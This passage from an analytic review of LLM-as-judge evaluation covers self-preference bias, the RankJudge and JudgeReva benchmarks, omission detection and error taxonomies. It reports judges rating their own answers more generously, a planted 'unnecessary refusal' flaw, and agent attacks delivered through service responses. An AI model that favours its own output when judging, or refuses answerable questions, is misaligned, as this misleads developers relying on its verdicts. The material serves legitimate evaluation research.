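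Some evidence counts against the charitable reading that the models' own answers really are better than the references. Qwen, with eight billion parameters, preferred its own answers nearly as often as GPT-5.4 did, although it could hardly tell the reference from a flawed copy. It seems unlikely that its answers were really better that often. *VIABench*, a set of videos collected from blind people, shows that current models still struggle to assist them, especially when the model should give a warning unprompted. However, a model's mediocre answer could still be better than the reference if the reference is also mediocre.

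A better test holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank that the author gave it from the average rank that the other seven judges gave it:

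$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq \text{author}} r_k - r_{\text{author}}.$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive $D$ means the author ranked the answer higher than the others did. All eight models had a positive average $D$, and the overall average was 1.22 places.

An answer ranked $r$ among eight beats $(8 - r)/7$ of its competitors, so each place changes its win rate by $1/7$. We can therefore calculate how often each model's answers won according to the other judges.

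| Model | Win rate according to itself | Win rate according to the other seven | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | 9.3 |
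| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |

Opus 5 and Sol both ranked their own answers far ahead. The other judges largely agreed with Opus 5, but they considered Sol's answers about average. GPT-5.4's 94.2% could reflect either situation, and a win rate alone isn't enough to determine which. The two OpenAI models in this later study had the largest bias, so GPT-5.4's figure is more likely to be inflated too. But the bias varies a lot with the task. When the same models ranked simulated consultations with patients, Sol's bias averaged 0.89 places, compared with 2.94 before.

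The models favored their own answers even when they were not told who had written them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the writers' names for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A model may favor its own style, or it may reach the same conclusion when judging as it did when answering. The second possibility is particularly worrying in visual assistance, because a model that misreads a bus number when it answers may misread it again when it judges, and so approve its own mistake.

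The other seven judges are not a neutral standard, because models share many preferences. In this study, for instance, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. The physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete when the paper appeared, so it could not yet show which judges were right.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found the same tendency in judgments about images. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images, and each then scored all the captions. The researchers put each judge's average scores on a common scale to cancel out differences in strictness, then did the same for each captioning model to cancel out differences in quality. After both adjustments, all twelve models' scores for their own captions were above zero, which means that each rated its own captions more generously than the average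 judge did.

The strongest case was InternVL2.5-8B, an older model related to one of VIABLE's judges, with a score of 3.02. The maximum is about 3.3, which a judge reaches only if it alone differs from the other eleven. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption a high score despite an invented detail, while the other judges scored it lower. The method measures how unusual a judge's scoring of its own output is, but not how many comparisons that scoring would change. The models are also older than GPT-5.4.

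Neither study tested answers for blind users. Showing GPT-5.4's answers and the references to other judges would be an easy way to narrow down the explanations for the 94.2%, but blind people's own preferences would be more informative. Kim, An and colleagues (2025) argue that existing model judges don't meet the particular requirements of evaluating descriptions for blind and low-vision users, so a panel of such judges could agree and still be wrong.

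### Newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 but seem to have no published VIABLE scores. GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all showed self-preference in the medical study, which suggests that it has persisted, but the study had no error-naming task.

The closest newer evidence on diagnosis comes from a different task. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) tested a system that reads the record of an AI agent's work, identifies the failures and reconstructs their causes. The study ran the system with each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1 was the best at identifying failures, scoring 41.9 on one measure and 54.9 on another. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but they are not comparable with VIABLE's percentages because the records are long and the rules are different.

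## Finding the flawed turn in a conversation and naming its flaw

Zhao and colleagues scored choosing the better answer and naming the error as separate tasks. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores them together. A judge reads two conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw planted in a single turn. It must identify the better conversation, the flawed turn in the other, and which of seven types the flaw is. It gets credit only if all three answers are right.

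If the conversations have three turns, as in the published examples, guessing gets all three parts right only once in 42 attempts:

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{7} = \frac{1}{42} \approx 2.4\%.$$

A judge that picks the better conversation by luck will therefore get credit for only one in 21 of those lucky verdicts.

A judge can earn credit for finding the flaw even if the flaw didn't decide its verdict. The prompt defines the seven types and says that the worse conversation has exactly one bad response, so a judge could prefer one conversation for its length and then search the other for a flaw that fits one of the types. Like VIABLE's diagnosis task, the test also doesn't measure how often a judge finds flaws in a sound conversation.

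Finding the flawed turn matters because a misunderstanding early in a conversation can distort everything after it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a system that estimates which earlier message an assistant misread and revises only that reading. The system recovered from failed conversations in 46 to 79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative tested.

### Seven flaws, and the same pressure on both assistants

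Tang and colleagues wanted flaws that a capable assistant might show over several turns and that a reader could miss when skimming. They left out plain factual error because they expected the other flaw types to cover it.

| Type | In the flawed turn, the assistant | In the better conversation, the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Quietly contradicts an earlier correct claim, for example by turning "primary factor" into "one of several factors" | Stays consistent, or says openly what has changed |
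| Evasion | Sounds thorough but hedges on the main point or drifts away from it | Answers directly, with exact figures and terms |
| Disorganization | Buries the correct answer in a muddle | Puts the key point first |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't support | Admits that the document doesn't say |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks an earlier instruction, such as to skip a topic | Keeps following it |
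| Missing clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question and answers confidently | Asks what the user means |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims to lack information that the document contains | Answers from the document |

VIABLE's pairs differ only where the planted error is, so a judge can find the error by comparing the two texts. Tang and colleagues prevented this by having GPT-5.5 write the two conversations separately from the same document. That created another risk, because if only the flawed conversation contained an unanswerable question, a judge could learn to reject any conversation with one.

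Both assistants therefore face the same kind of difficulty. When the planted flaw is a fabricated answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits it doesn't know. The flawed turn must match the other turns in tone and length, and the order of the two conversations is random.

In one published pair, the document is a paper on a system for generating images. Both users ask whether certain indicator variables are learned. One assistant correctly says that they are not. The other explains what the variables do but says it can't determine from the material whether they are learned, although the answer is in the paper. The planted flaw is an unnecessary refusal. The better conversation also has noticeably longer answers, so a judge that prefers length would choose correctly. Requiring the judge to identify the flawed turn and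 the type of flaw as well makes that shortcut much less useful.

The same pair shows a drawback of the strict rule. The small model GPT-OSS-20B picked the right conversation and turn, and wrote that the assistant had expressed uncertainty about something the document states. But it labeled the flaw evasion, so it got no credit. Tang and colleagues call its reading defensible. The full definition of evasion includes hedging on the central claim, and the full definition of unnecessary refusal includes hedging on an answerable question, so the two types overlap.

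### From 1,200 pairs to 652

Tang and colleagues generated 400 pairs in each of three fields, using machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. GPT-5.5, which was given the intended answers, also checked the pairs.

| Filter | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,200 |
| The plan suits the document and the type of user | 6 | 1,194 |
| The conversations follow the plan, and only the chosen turn is flawed | 163 | 1,031 |
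| The document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn | 210 | 821 |
| The 21 judges are neither all right nor all wrong | 118 | 703 |
| The human audit found no problem | 17 | 686 |
| The pair is not among the hardest 5% for the judges | 34 | 652 |

The automatic checks affected disorganization the most. It accounts for 130 of the 163 pairs that failed the second check, and only 30 of its 174 pairs reached the final set. A slightly muddled answer may not count as flawed, and heavy rearranging tends to lose or distort a fact, which introduces a different flaw.

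Removing pairs on which all judges agreed makes sense for a ranking, since those pairs don't separate the judges, but it also hides failures that all the judges share. Of the 118 pairs removed at this step, 41 were labeled as missing a clarification, nearly a quarter of the 178 such pairs that had passed the automatic checks. The weakest judges almost never used that label, so every judge probably got these 41 pairs wrong. Some may have been mislabeled, but others may show a real shared weakness that can't be seen in the final ranking.

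For the audit, six of the researchers each labelled 20 pairs. Of the 120 pairs, 17 either didn't match the intended answer or had a flaw that fitted more than one type. Eleven of the 17 involved missing clarification, which VIABLE's judges also had trouble with. Both results suggest that this error is hard to define as well as hard to detect.

The audit is weaker evidence than independent labelling because each pair had only one auditor, who could see the intended answer and the judges' verdicts. The paper also calls the sample a random draw from the 703 pairs in one place and a set of suspect pairs in another. If the sample was random, about 83 of the 583 unaudited pairs would have similar problems. Even if all 34 pairs in the hardest 5% were among them, about 49 would remain, or 7.5% of the final set. If the auditors looked only at suspect pairs, the true figure is probably lower.

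Tang and colleagues dropped the hardest pairs because the problems they found were concentrated there. They also trained a small model on 100 pairs from each of three difficulty bands. The model scored more than twice as high when trained on the easiest band as when trained on the hardest. This fits the idea that the hardest pairs have more wrong labels, but a small model might also learn less from very hard pairs even when their labels are correct.

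### How 21 judges did

Each judge's attempt at a pair counts as a match, and the judge wins if it gets all three parts right. A Bradley–Terry model gives every judge a strength and every pair a difficulty on the same scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points and GPT-OSS-20B last with 762. For a pair whose difficulty is halfway between their strengths, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Gemini would succeed 97% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 3%.

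| Judge | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,959 | ±80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,867 | ±65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,724 | ±49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,706 | ±49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,631 | ±54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | ±43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,342 | ±37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 867 | ±42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 762 | ±45 |

Sonnet 4.6 scored above GPT-5.4 here but below it at naming errors on VIABLE. The margins overlap, and the tasks differ too much to tell from either result which model is better at diagnosing errors.

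The weakest judges label far too many flaws as evasion, exceeding its true share by as much as 41.6 percentage points. Evasion makes up about 17% of the final pairs, so a judge with the largest excess gives that label to about 58% of them, and at least seven in ten of those labels must be wrong. The same judges underuse the "missing clarification" label by about 15 points and "unnecessary refusal" by about 18.

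Tang and colleagues attribute this collapse to weak reasoning. They argue that the seven types can't overlap, because the share of flaws Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned to each type was within two percentage points of the true share. But a judge can mislabel individual flaws and still get the totals right if its mistakes cancel out. The paper's breakdown by type is better evidence, because it shows that the four best judges labeled most individual flaws correctly. The types are therefore distinct enough for a strong model to separate most of the time, but evasion is vague enough that a weak model uses it when unsure.

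To see how much the labels matter, Tang and colleagues ranked the judges again without requiring them to name the right type of flaw. The order barely changed, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.968 between the two rankings. Kendall's tau was 0.895, which implies that only about 11 of the 210 pairs of judges changed order. Requiring the type mainly spread the scores further apart. Different ways of marking translations likewise mostly agreed on which system was better.

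This comparison shows that when judges already have to find the flawed turn, also requiring them to name the flaw changes their ranking little. It does not test how judges rank when they only have to pick the better conversation. That ranking might be quite different, and Tang and colleagues publish no overall accuracy for the verdict alone.

The paper gives a full breakdown for one pair, based on an agrochemical company's annual report, in which the flaw is evasion. Of the 21 judges, 17 picked the better conversation; 13 of those got all three parts right, and the other four blamed the wrong turn. GPT-OSS-20B got full credit and GPT-5.5 got none. All 21 chose evasion as the type, including those that choose it for almost everything, so the type added no information on this pair.

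Evaluations of AI agents use similar joint measures. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) counts a reported error as correct only if both its location in the record and its category match the human annotation. Locating an error is difficult even without having to categorize it. In *CatchBench* (2026), eleven models tried to identify the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs, and eight of them matched the human label in 33 to 45% of cases. *AgentRx* (2026) found that asking for the step first and its category afterwards often made the category more accurate but could make the step less accurate.

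### The model that writes the conversations has an advantage

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations and also ranked second as a judge. To test for bias, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, of which 107 pairs passed the filters. On this set, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

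With so few pairs, the margins of error would be about two and a half times as wide as in the main ranking, so chance could explain part of each move. But both models did better on the conversations they had written, which makes a real advantage likely.

Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but it differs from a model's preference for its own answer over another model's. The same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so favoring its own style wouldn't help it choose between them. More likely, GPT-5.5 interprets the labels the same way when writing and when judging, so it may recognize as evasion what it planted as evasion. The answer key would then partly reflect one model's interpretation of the seven types.

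Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets, though it wrote neither. However, it helped draw up the list of flaw types by checking sample conversations against a draft and proposing additions. Both sets use that list, so the second set can't show whether this gave Gemini an advantage.

Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6 in the main test. Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts, some with explicit rules for telling evasion apart from similar flaws, but none brought Opus 4.7 up to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6. They concluded that prompting can't close a gap in capability. However, Opus 4.7 reached third place with the original prompt when it judged conversations it had written, so its low rank may partly reflect a different reading of the labels.

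### Scoring each conversation on its own

Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation in 100 of the pairs separately, from 1 to 10. They counted the higher-scoring conversation as the judge's choice and split the credit for ties. The resulting ranking of judges had a correlation of 0.809 with the pairwise ranking on the same conversations. Kendall's tau was 0.660, so about 36 of the 210 pairs of judges changed order, compared with 11 when the flaw type no longer counted.

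Some of the difference may come from the scoring rules. With single scores, credit depended on which conversation scored higher, while the main pairwise test also required identifying the flawed turn and the type of flaw. If the comparison kept that requirement for pairwise judgments, the two methods differed in both the prompt and the standard for success.

Tang and colleagues consider pairs better for separating judges, but single scores show how far apart a judge rates the two conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversation more than 4 points above the flawed one on average, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. The instructions reserve 10 for a clean conversation and 4 to 6 for one with a clear but moderate flaw, so a gap of at least 4 is about right. A judge with a gap of half a point might still choose correctly in a pair, but a developer reading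 its scores would conclude that nothing much was wrong.

A single judge can also contradict itself when the method changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often scored one answer higher but chose the other when comparing the two directly. The study suggests that models' internal scale is poorly calibrated, and that a second answer gives them something concrete to measure against.

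### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

RankJudge can check a judge's reason because each pair has one planted flaw. Ordinary preference pairs have no planted flaw, so *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the reasons that human annotators had written. For 1,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 broke the annotators' comments into separate criticisms, usually four or five per pair. Each of 19 models then judged the pairs, listing its reasons before giving a verdict. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the human criticisms, counting each reason only once, and calculated the share of those criticisms that the judge had found.

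The best models found only about 40% of the human criticisms. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the criticisms. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the answer that the annotators preferred. While o3 noticed that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, o3-mini praised the preferred answer for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

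A judge that scores 40% may be wrong in fewer than 60% of its reasons, because it gets no credit for a valid criticism that the annotators didn't mention, and it could list only five reasons even when they had made seven. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, since both were scored against the same list. Wang and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model hides its real goals during training, but their results show that the judges' reasons are shallow without showing any intention to deceive.

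Training a judge only to give the right verdict can make its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 model for matching human verdicts, the share of human criticisms it found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the judge found 37% of the criticisms and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The larger of the two models trained this way also chose the better answer more often, averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks compared with 80.3% for training on verdicts alone.

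Reviewers have also found lucky verdicts by reading judges' explanations. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges accepted or rejected an answer after reading other models' arguments about it. Reviewers described 30 to 75% of a weak judge's correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the debate format, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them. Other studies, such as *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), check a judge's reasons only when its verdict is correct.

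A judge can appear to detect faults that are not visible in its input. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in a simulated customer-support agent's work, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply still flagged 34 to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because its input was identical in both cases.

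Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. The result was zero for these four types. Given every step and instructions to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99% of all the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean one.

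A judge can also make the opposite mistake, finding the right place but reaching the wrong verdict. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. On one set of notes, models sometimes called both versions erroneous. In 38% of those pairs on average, they had cited the relevant sentence in both notes, including the one where it was correct. A score for location alone would count the model's answer on the faulty note as a success, whereas RankJudge's rule also requires the judge to choose the right conversation.

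## Pairwise accuracy broken down by the kind of planted error

RankJudge requires the judge to diagnose the error. In a less demanding test, researchers plant a known type of error in one of two answers and ask the judge only which answer is better. They can then report accuracy for each type of error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, from October 2026, reports this for seven judges and four types of error. It also tests whether correct verdicts stay correct when the presentation changes and whether the judge mentions the planted error in its reason.

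### Eight measures for each judge

The table applies the four errors to an invented answer: "Ibuprofen often eases back pain because it reduces inflammation, but people with stomach ulcers should avoid it."

| Error | What changes | The example after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | The answer gains one plausible but unsupported claim | Adds that a 2019 trial found it worked for 94% of patients |
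| Reversed logic | One logical relationship flips, such as cause and effect | Says it reduces inflammation because it eases the pain |
| Overclaim | Hedging disappears, so a qualified statement becomes absolute | Says it "always" eases back pain |
| Omission | One essential limiting condition disappears | Leaves out the warning about ulcers |

Overclaims and omissions both involve removing words, but only an overclaim leaves a false sentence in the answer.

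The judge receives each pair in both orders and must choose A or B, so guessing scores 50% on every type of error. Its instructions are to choose the answer that is "more accurate, complete, and reliable", so completeness is an explicit criterion.

Three robustness measures require the judge to be right twice: before and after a more formal rewrite, before and after padding the flawed answer to about twice its length, and with the two answers shown in each order. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Measuring consistency alone would also credit a judge that was wrong both times. GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders 80.9% of the time, but chose the correct answer in both orders only 61.0% of the time.

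For the eighth measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the reasons given for correct verdicts identify the planted error. It agreed with a human annotator on 110 of 120 reasons, but the annotator could see its labels. Sonnet 4.6 was stricter in all ten disagreements, six of which concerned omissions.

### How the researchers made the pairs

The test set, JudgeReva, has 2,092 base pairs, 523 for each type of error. The questions come from existing tests of medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the short multiple-choice answers into explanations of three to five sentences and wrote a flawed version of each answer. In a separate call, it rated how subtle the error was on a five-point scale. If the rating was below 4, it generated the flawed version again, up to three times.

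Even then, 431 pairs never reached a 4. Of these, 254 were omissions, almost half of all the omission pairs. One researcher confirmed that the intended error was present in all 431. Leaving them out changed no judge's omission score by more than 1.7 points.

The scores depend heavily on which model writes the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, all seven judges did worse, by as much as 40 points on fabricated facts, although GPT-4o rated the two sets about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges hardly changed for three of the four types of error, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 1.00, but for omissions the correlation was only 0.25.

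### The profiles on the full set

| Judge | Fabricated fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Right after restyling | Right after padding | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 82% | 87% |
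| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 64% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 83% | 51% | 61% |

With 523 pairs per error type, sampling error is at most about four points either way. The nine-point gap on omissions between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini is therefore probably not due to chance, even though Sonnet is a much better judge overall.

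GPT-4o-mini may do well on omissions partly because it favors long answers. Deleting a condition usually makes an answer shorter, so a judge that favors length would tend to pick the complete answer even without detecting the omission. The same preference would lower its accuracy when the flawed answer is padded, and GPT-4o-mini is the least accurate of the seven judges on padding. The judges' rankings on omissions and on padding correlate at −0.75.

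Sonnet's weakness on omissions also depends on the order of the answers. When the correct answer came first, there were only 39 omission pairs that any of the seven judges got wrong. Sonnet gave about 146 wrong verdicts on omissions across both orders, so more than 100 of them must have come when the correct answer was second.

### Testing the omission result on harder pairs

Most scores on the full set are above 90%, which leaves little room to tell judges apart. The researchers therefore made two harder sets. One contains the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. On the pairs in this set with a planted omission, Sonnet scored 59.2% (95% interval 46 to 72) and Haiku 70.5% (56 to 83).

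The other hard set avoids this circularity because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a sample of the original pairs to make them harder, regardless of how the judges had done on them. This produced 139 usable pairs. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The column for reversed logic and overclaims is derived from the other published figures and has no interval.

| Judge | Overall | Right in both orders | Omission | Fabricated fact | Reversed logic or overclaim |
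|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% (70–82) | 71.2% (63–78) | 36.7% (23–52) | 80.8% (69–91) | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% (65–79) | 66.2% (58–75) | 38.3% (23–53) | 71.8% (59–86) | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% (64–78) | 65.7% (58–74) | 38.3% (22–53) | 66.7% (53–78) | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% (63–77) | 62.6% (55–71) | 33.3% (18–48) | 76.9% (65–88) | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% (62–75) | 58.3% (51–66) | 56.7% (42–72) | 56.4% (44–69) | 80% |
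| GPT-4o | 59.7% (53–67) | 51.1% (42–60) | 36.7% (23–52) | 42.3% (28–56) | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% (44–59) | 38.8% (30–47) | 51.7% (38–65) | 26.9% (15–38) | 64% |

The paper describes Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini as the judges "most sensitive to omitted qualifications" and notes that both rank in the bottom three overall. But both judges' intervals include 50%, which is about what a judge that never detected an omission would score, so they may not be sensitive to omissions at all. The result is based on only 30 pairs. The rank correlation of −0.33 between overall accuracy and omission accuracy is also weak evidence, because with seven judges it would need to reach about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

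The other five judges scored between 33% and 38%, so they chose the answer with the omission about two times in three. Only Haiku's interval excludes 50%, so these low scores could still be due to chance. If they aren't, the way Gemini hardened the pairs could explain them. Gemini put a minor flaw into each correct answer and added one or two true statements to each flawed one. A judge that spots the minor flaw but misses the omission will choose wrongly, while a weaker judge that misses both can only guess. Some of the added flaws may also have been worse than the omissions, which would make the answer key wrong for those pairs.

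GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem and chose the answer with the fabricated fact nearly three-quarters of the time, as if the invented detail counted in that answer's favour.

The full set better supports the paper's broader conclusion that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge handles omissions, since Sonnet's deficit there is measured on 523 pairs. The hard set is more useful for comparing error types within one judge. Sonnet scored 91% on reversed logic and overclaims but 37% on omissions, a gap far too large to be sampling error.

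Profiles also let developers recalculate overall accuracy for the mix of errors they expect. Omissions make up only 22% of the hard set, but they can be much more common in practice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors. On the hard set's other errors, Sonnet was right 87.2% of the time and Llama 71.6%. If omissions make up a share $w$ of the errors, the two judges are equally accurate when

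$$0.872(1-w) + 0.367w = 0.716(1-w) + 0.567w,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.44$. Above that share Llama would come out ahead, but only because it guesses on omissions where Sonnet tends to choose wrongly. A developer with mostly omissions to find should not rely on either.

Breaking down pairwise accuracy by kind of error requires pairs with labelled errors, which are scarce. Of the six pairwise benchmarks in the study, only JudgeReva labels omissions and overclaims.

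### Why omissions are hard to detect

As with VIABLE's answers for blind users, a judge can find an omission only by working out what the answer should have contained. It must then decide whether the missing part matters.

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on answers with planted errors, including 69 that lacked a critical fact. It compared each answer with the original in both orders and could call a tie. Depending on the prompt, it failed to choose the original in both orders for 65 to 93% of the answers with a missing fact. It never preferred the incomplete answer in both orders. It overlooked the missing fact and either called a tie or changed its verdict with the order.

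Compared with a general prompt, a prompt that directed GPT-4-Turbo's attention to invented content raised the number of negated facts it caught from 39 to 61 out of 91, but lowered the number of missing facts it caught from 24 to 5 out of 69. Even when given the original answer as a reference, GPT-4-Turbo still gave a perfect score to 52% of the answers with a missing fact, compared with at most 9% for any other type of factual error.

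The way language models process text may partly explain this. As Fox and colleagues describe it, *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document next to an edited one. The models were good at finding insertions, but their scores fell by 56.9% on average when they had to find deletions. The proposed cause is that attention works by matching against pieces of text, and a gap provides nothing to match. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the loss, but an evaluator can't use this fix without already knowing where the gaps are.

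Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes, using the transcript of each consultation as the source. The judge scored a sound note and a flawed one separately, and they counted how often the flawed note scored lower, with ties counting as half. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored lower in 79 to 94% of cases when content had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when content had been omitted. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such judges commercially.

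The judge's success rate on omissions rose from 57% to 79% on a held-out set of pairs when a model first listed the facts established in the transcript and the judge then checked the note for each one. When the judge was given the list but still asked for a single score, it reached only 63%, so most of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Rewording the prompt, optimizing it automatically and asking repeatedly made little difference.

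Despite this improvement, a fuller version of the method correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, well below the ordinary judges, because a list of expected facts doesn't show what else the note contains. The method also has to decide which missing facts matter, since a good note can leave out minor details. When it flagged only missing critical facts, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. Including less important facts raised these figures to 59.0% and 35.7%.

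Results in radiology are more mixed. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) planted one to three false findings in some reports and removed one to three findings from others. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each altered report with the original and counted the errors. Its counts had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.91 with the number of planted false findings, but only 0.74 to 0.75 with the number of removed findings. All the models tested undercounted missing findings when more than one had been removed.

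This difference disappeared on real errors that radiologists had counted in chest X-ray reports, where agreement was between 0.52 and 0.59 for both false and missing findings. Planted false findings may be unusually easy to spot, or the radiologists' counts may be too noisy to show a difference. Either way, a gap measured on planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

Human reviewers may not share the models' weakness with omissions. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, and weren't noticeably worse at catching omissions. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

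All seven judges in the JudgeReva study belong to earlier model generations. GPT-5 models have succeeded GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 models have succeeded the two Gemini 2.5 judges, and Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and Anthropic now offers Haiku 5.5 alongside Haiku 4.5. The individual scores are of limited use for choosing a judge today, but a newer model also had difficulty with omissions. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked the flawed clinical note below the sound one in 95 to 96% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 55 to 68% of pairs with an omission.

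## Testing whether an error category names the cause

Labelling an error as an omission doesn't explain why it happened. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test question about what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained how it works, but listed none of the inactive ingredients. A model analysing the answer labelled this the omission of a required list, and most people would agree. But GPT-4o may have taken the question as a general one about the drug, in which case a clearer question would help. Or it may not have known the inactive ingredients, in which case giving it the package leaflet would help.

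Annotators can therefore agree on a label that misstates why a model failed. The answer itself may even cause their agreement, as when a poor overall impression leads raters to mark factual errors that aren't there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful ones had reached the agent through a response from an online service. However, 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers built it, rather than agents trusting such responses too much.

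There are three ways to test a taxonomy. A coverage test checks whether the errors that occur fit a category on the list. A reproducibility test checks whether other people or models assign the same categories, or arrive at the same list independently. An intervention test removes the supposed cause and checks whether the error disappears. Only the intervention test examines causes directly, but the other two can show that a list needs work first.

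### Building a list from the errors themselves

ErrorMap is a method for inducing a taxonomy, which means deriving categories from observed errors instead of choosing them in advance. It uses the language model gpt-oss-120b at every step.

1. The model receives a wrong answer, the question, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and identifies the first major error. It then describes that error in a short label of its own wording.
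3. It reads a batch of these labels and groups them into categories with definitions. It revises the categories as more batches arrive, then reviews the final list for overlaps.
4. It assigns each label to the best-fitting category, or to "Other" if none fits.
5. It can repeat steps 3 and 4 within a category to create subcategories.

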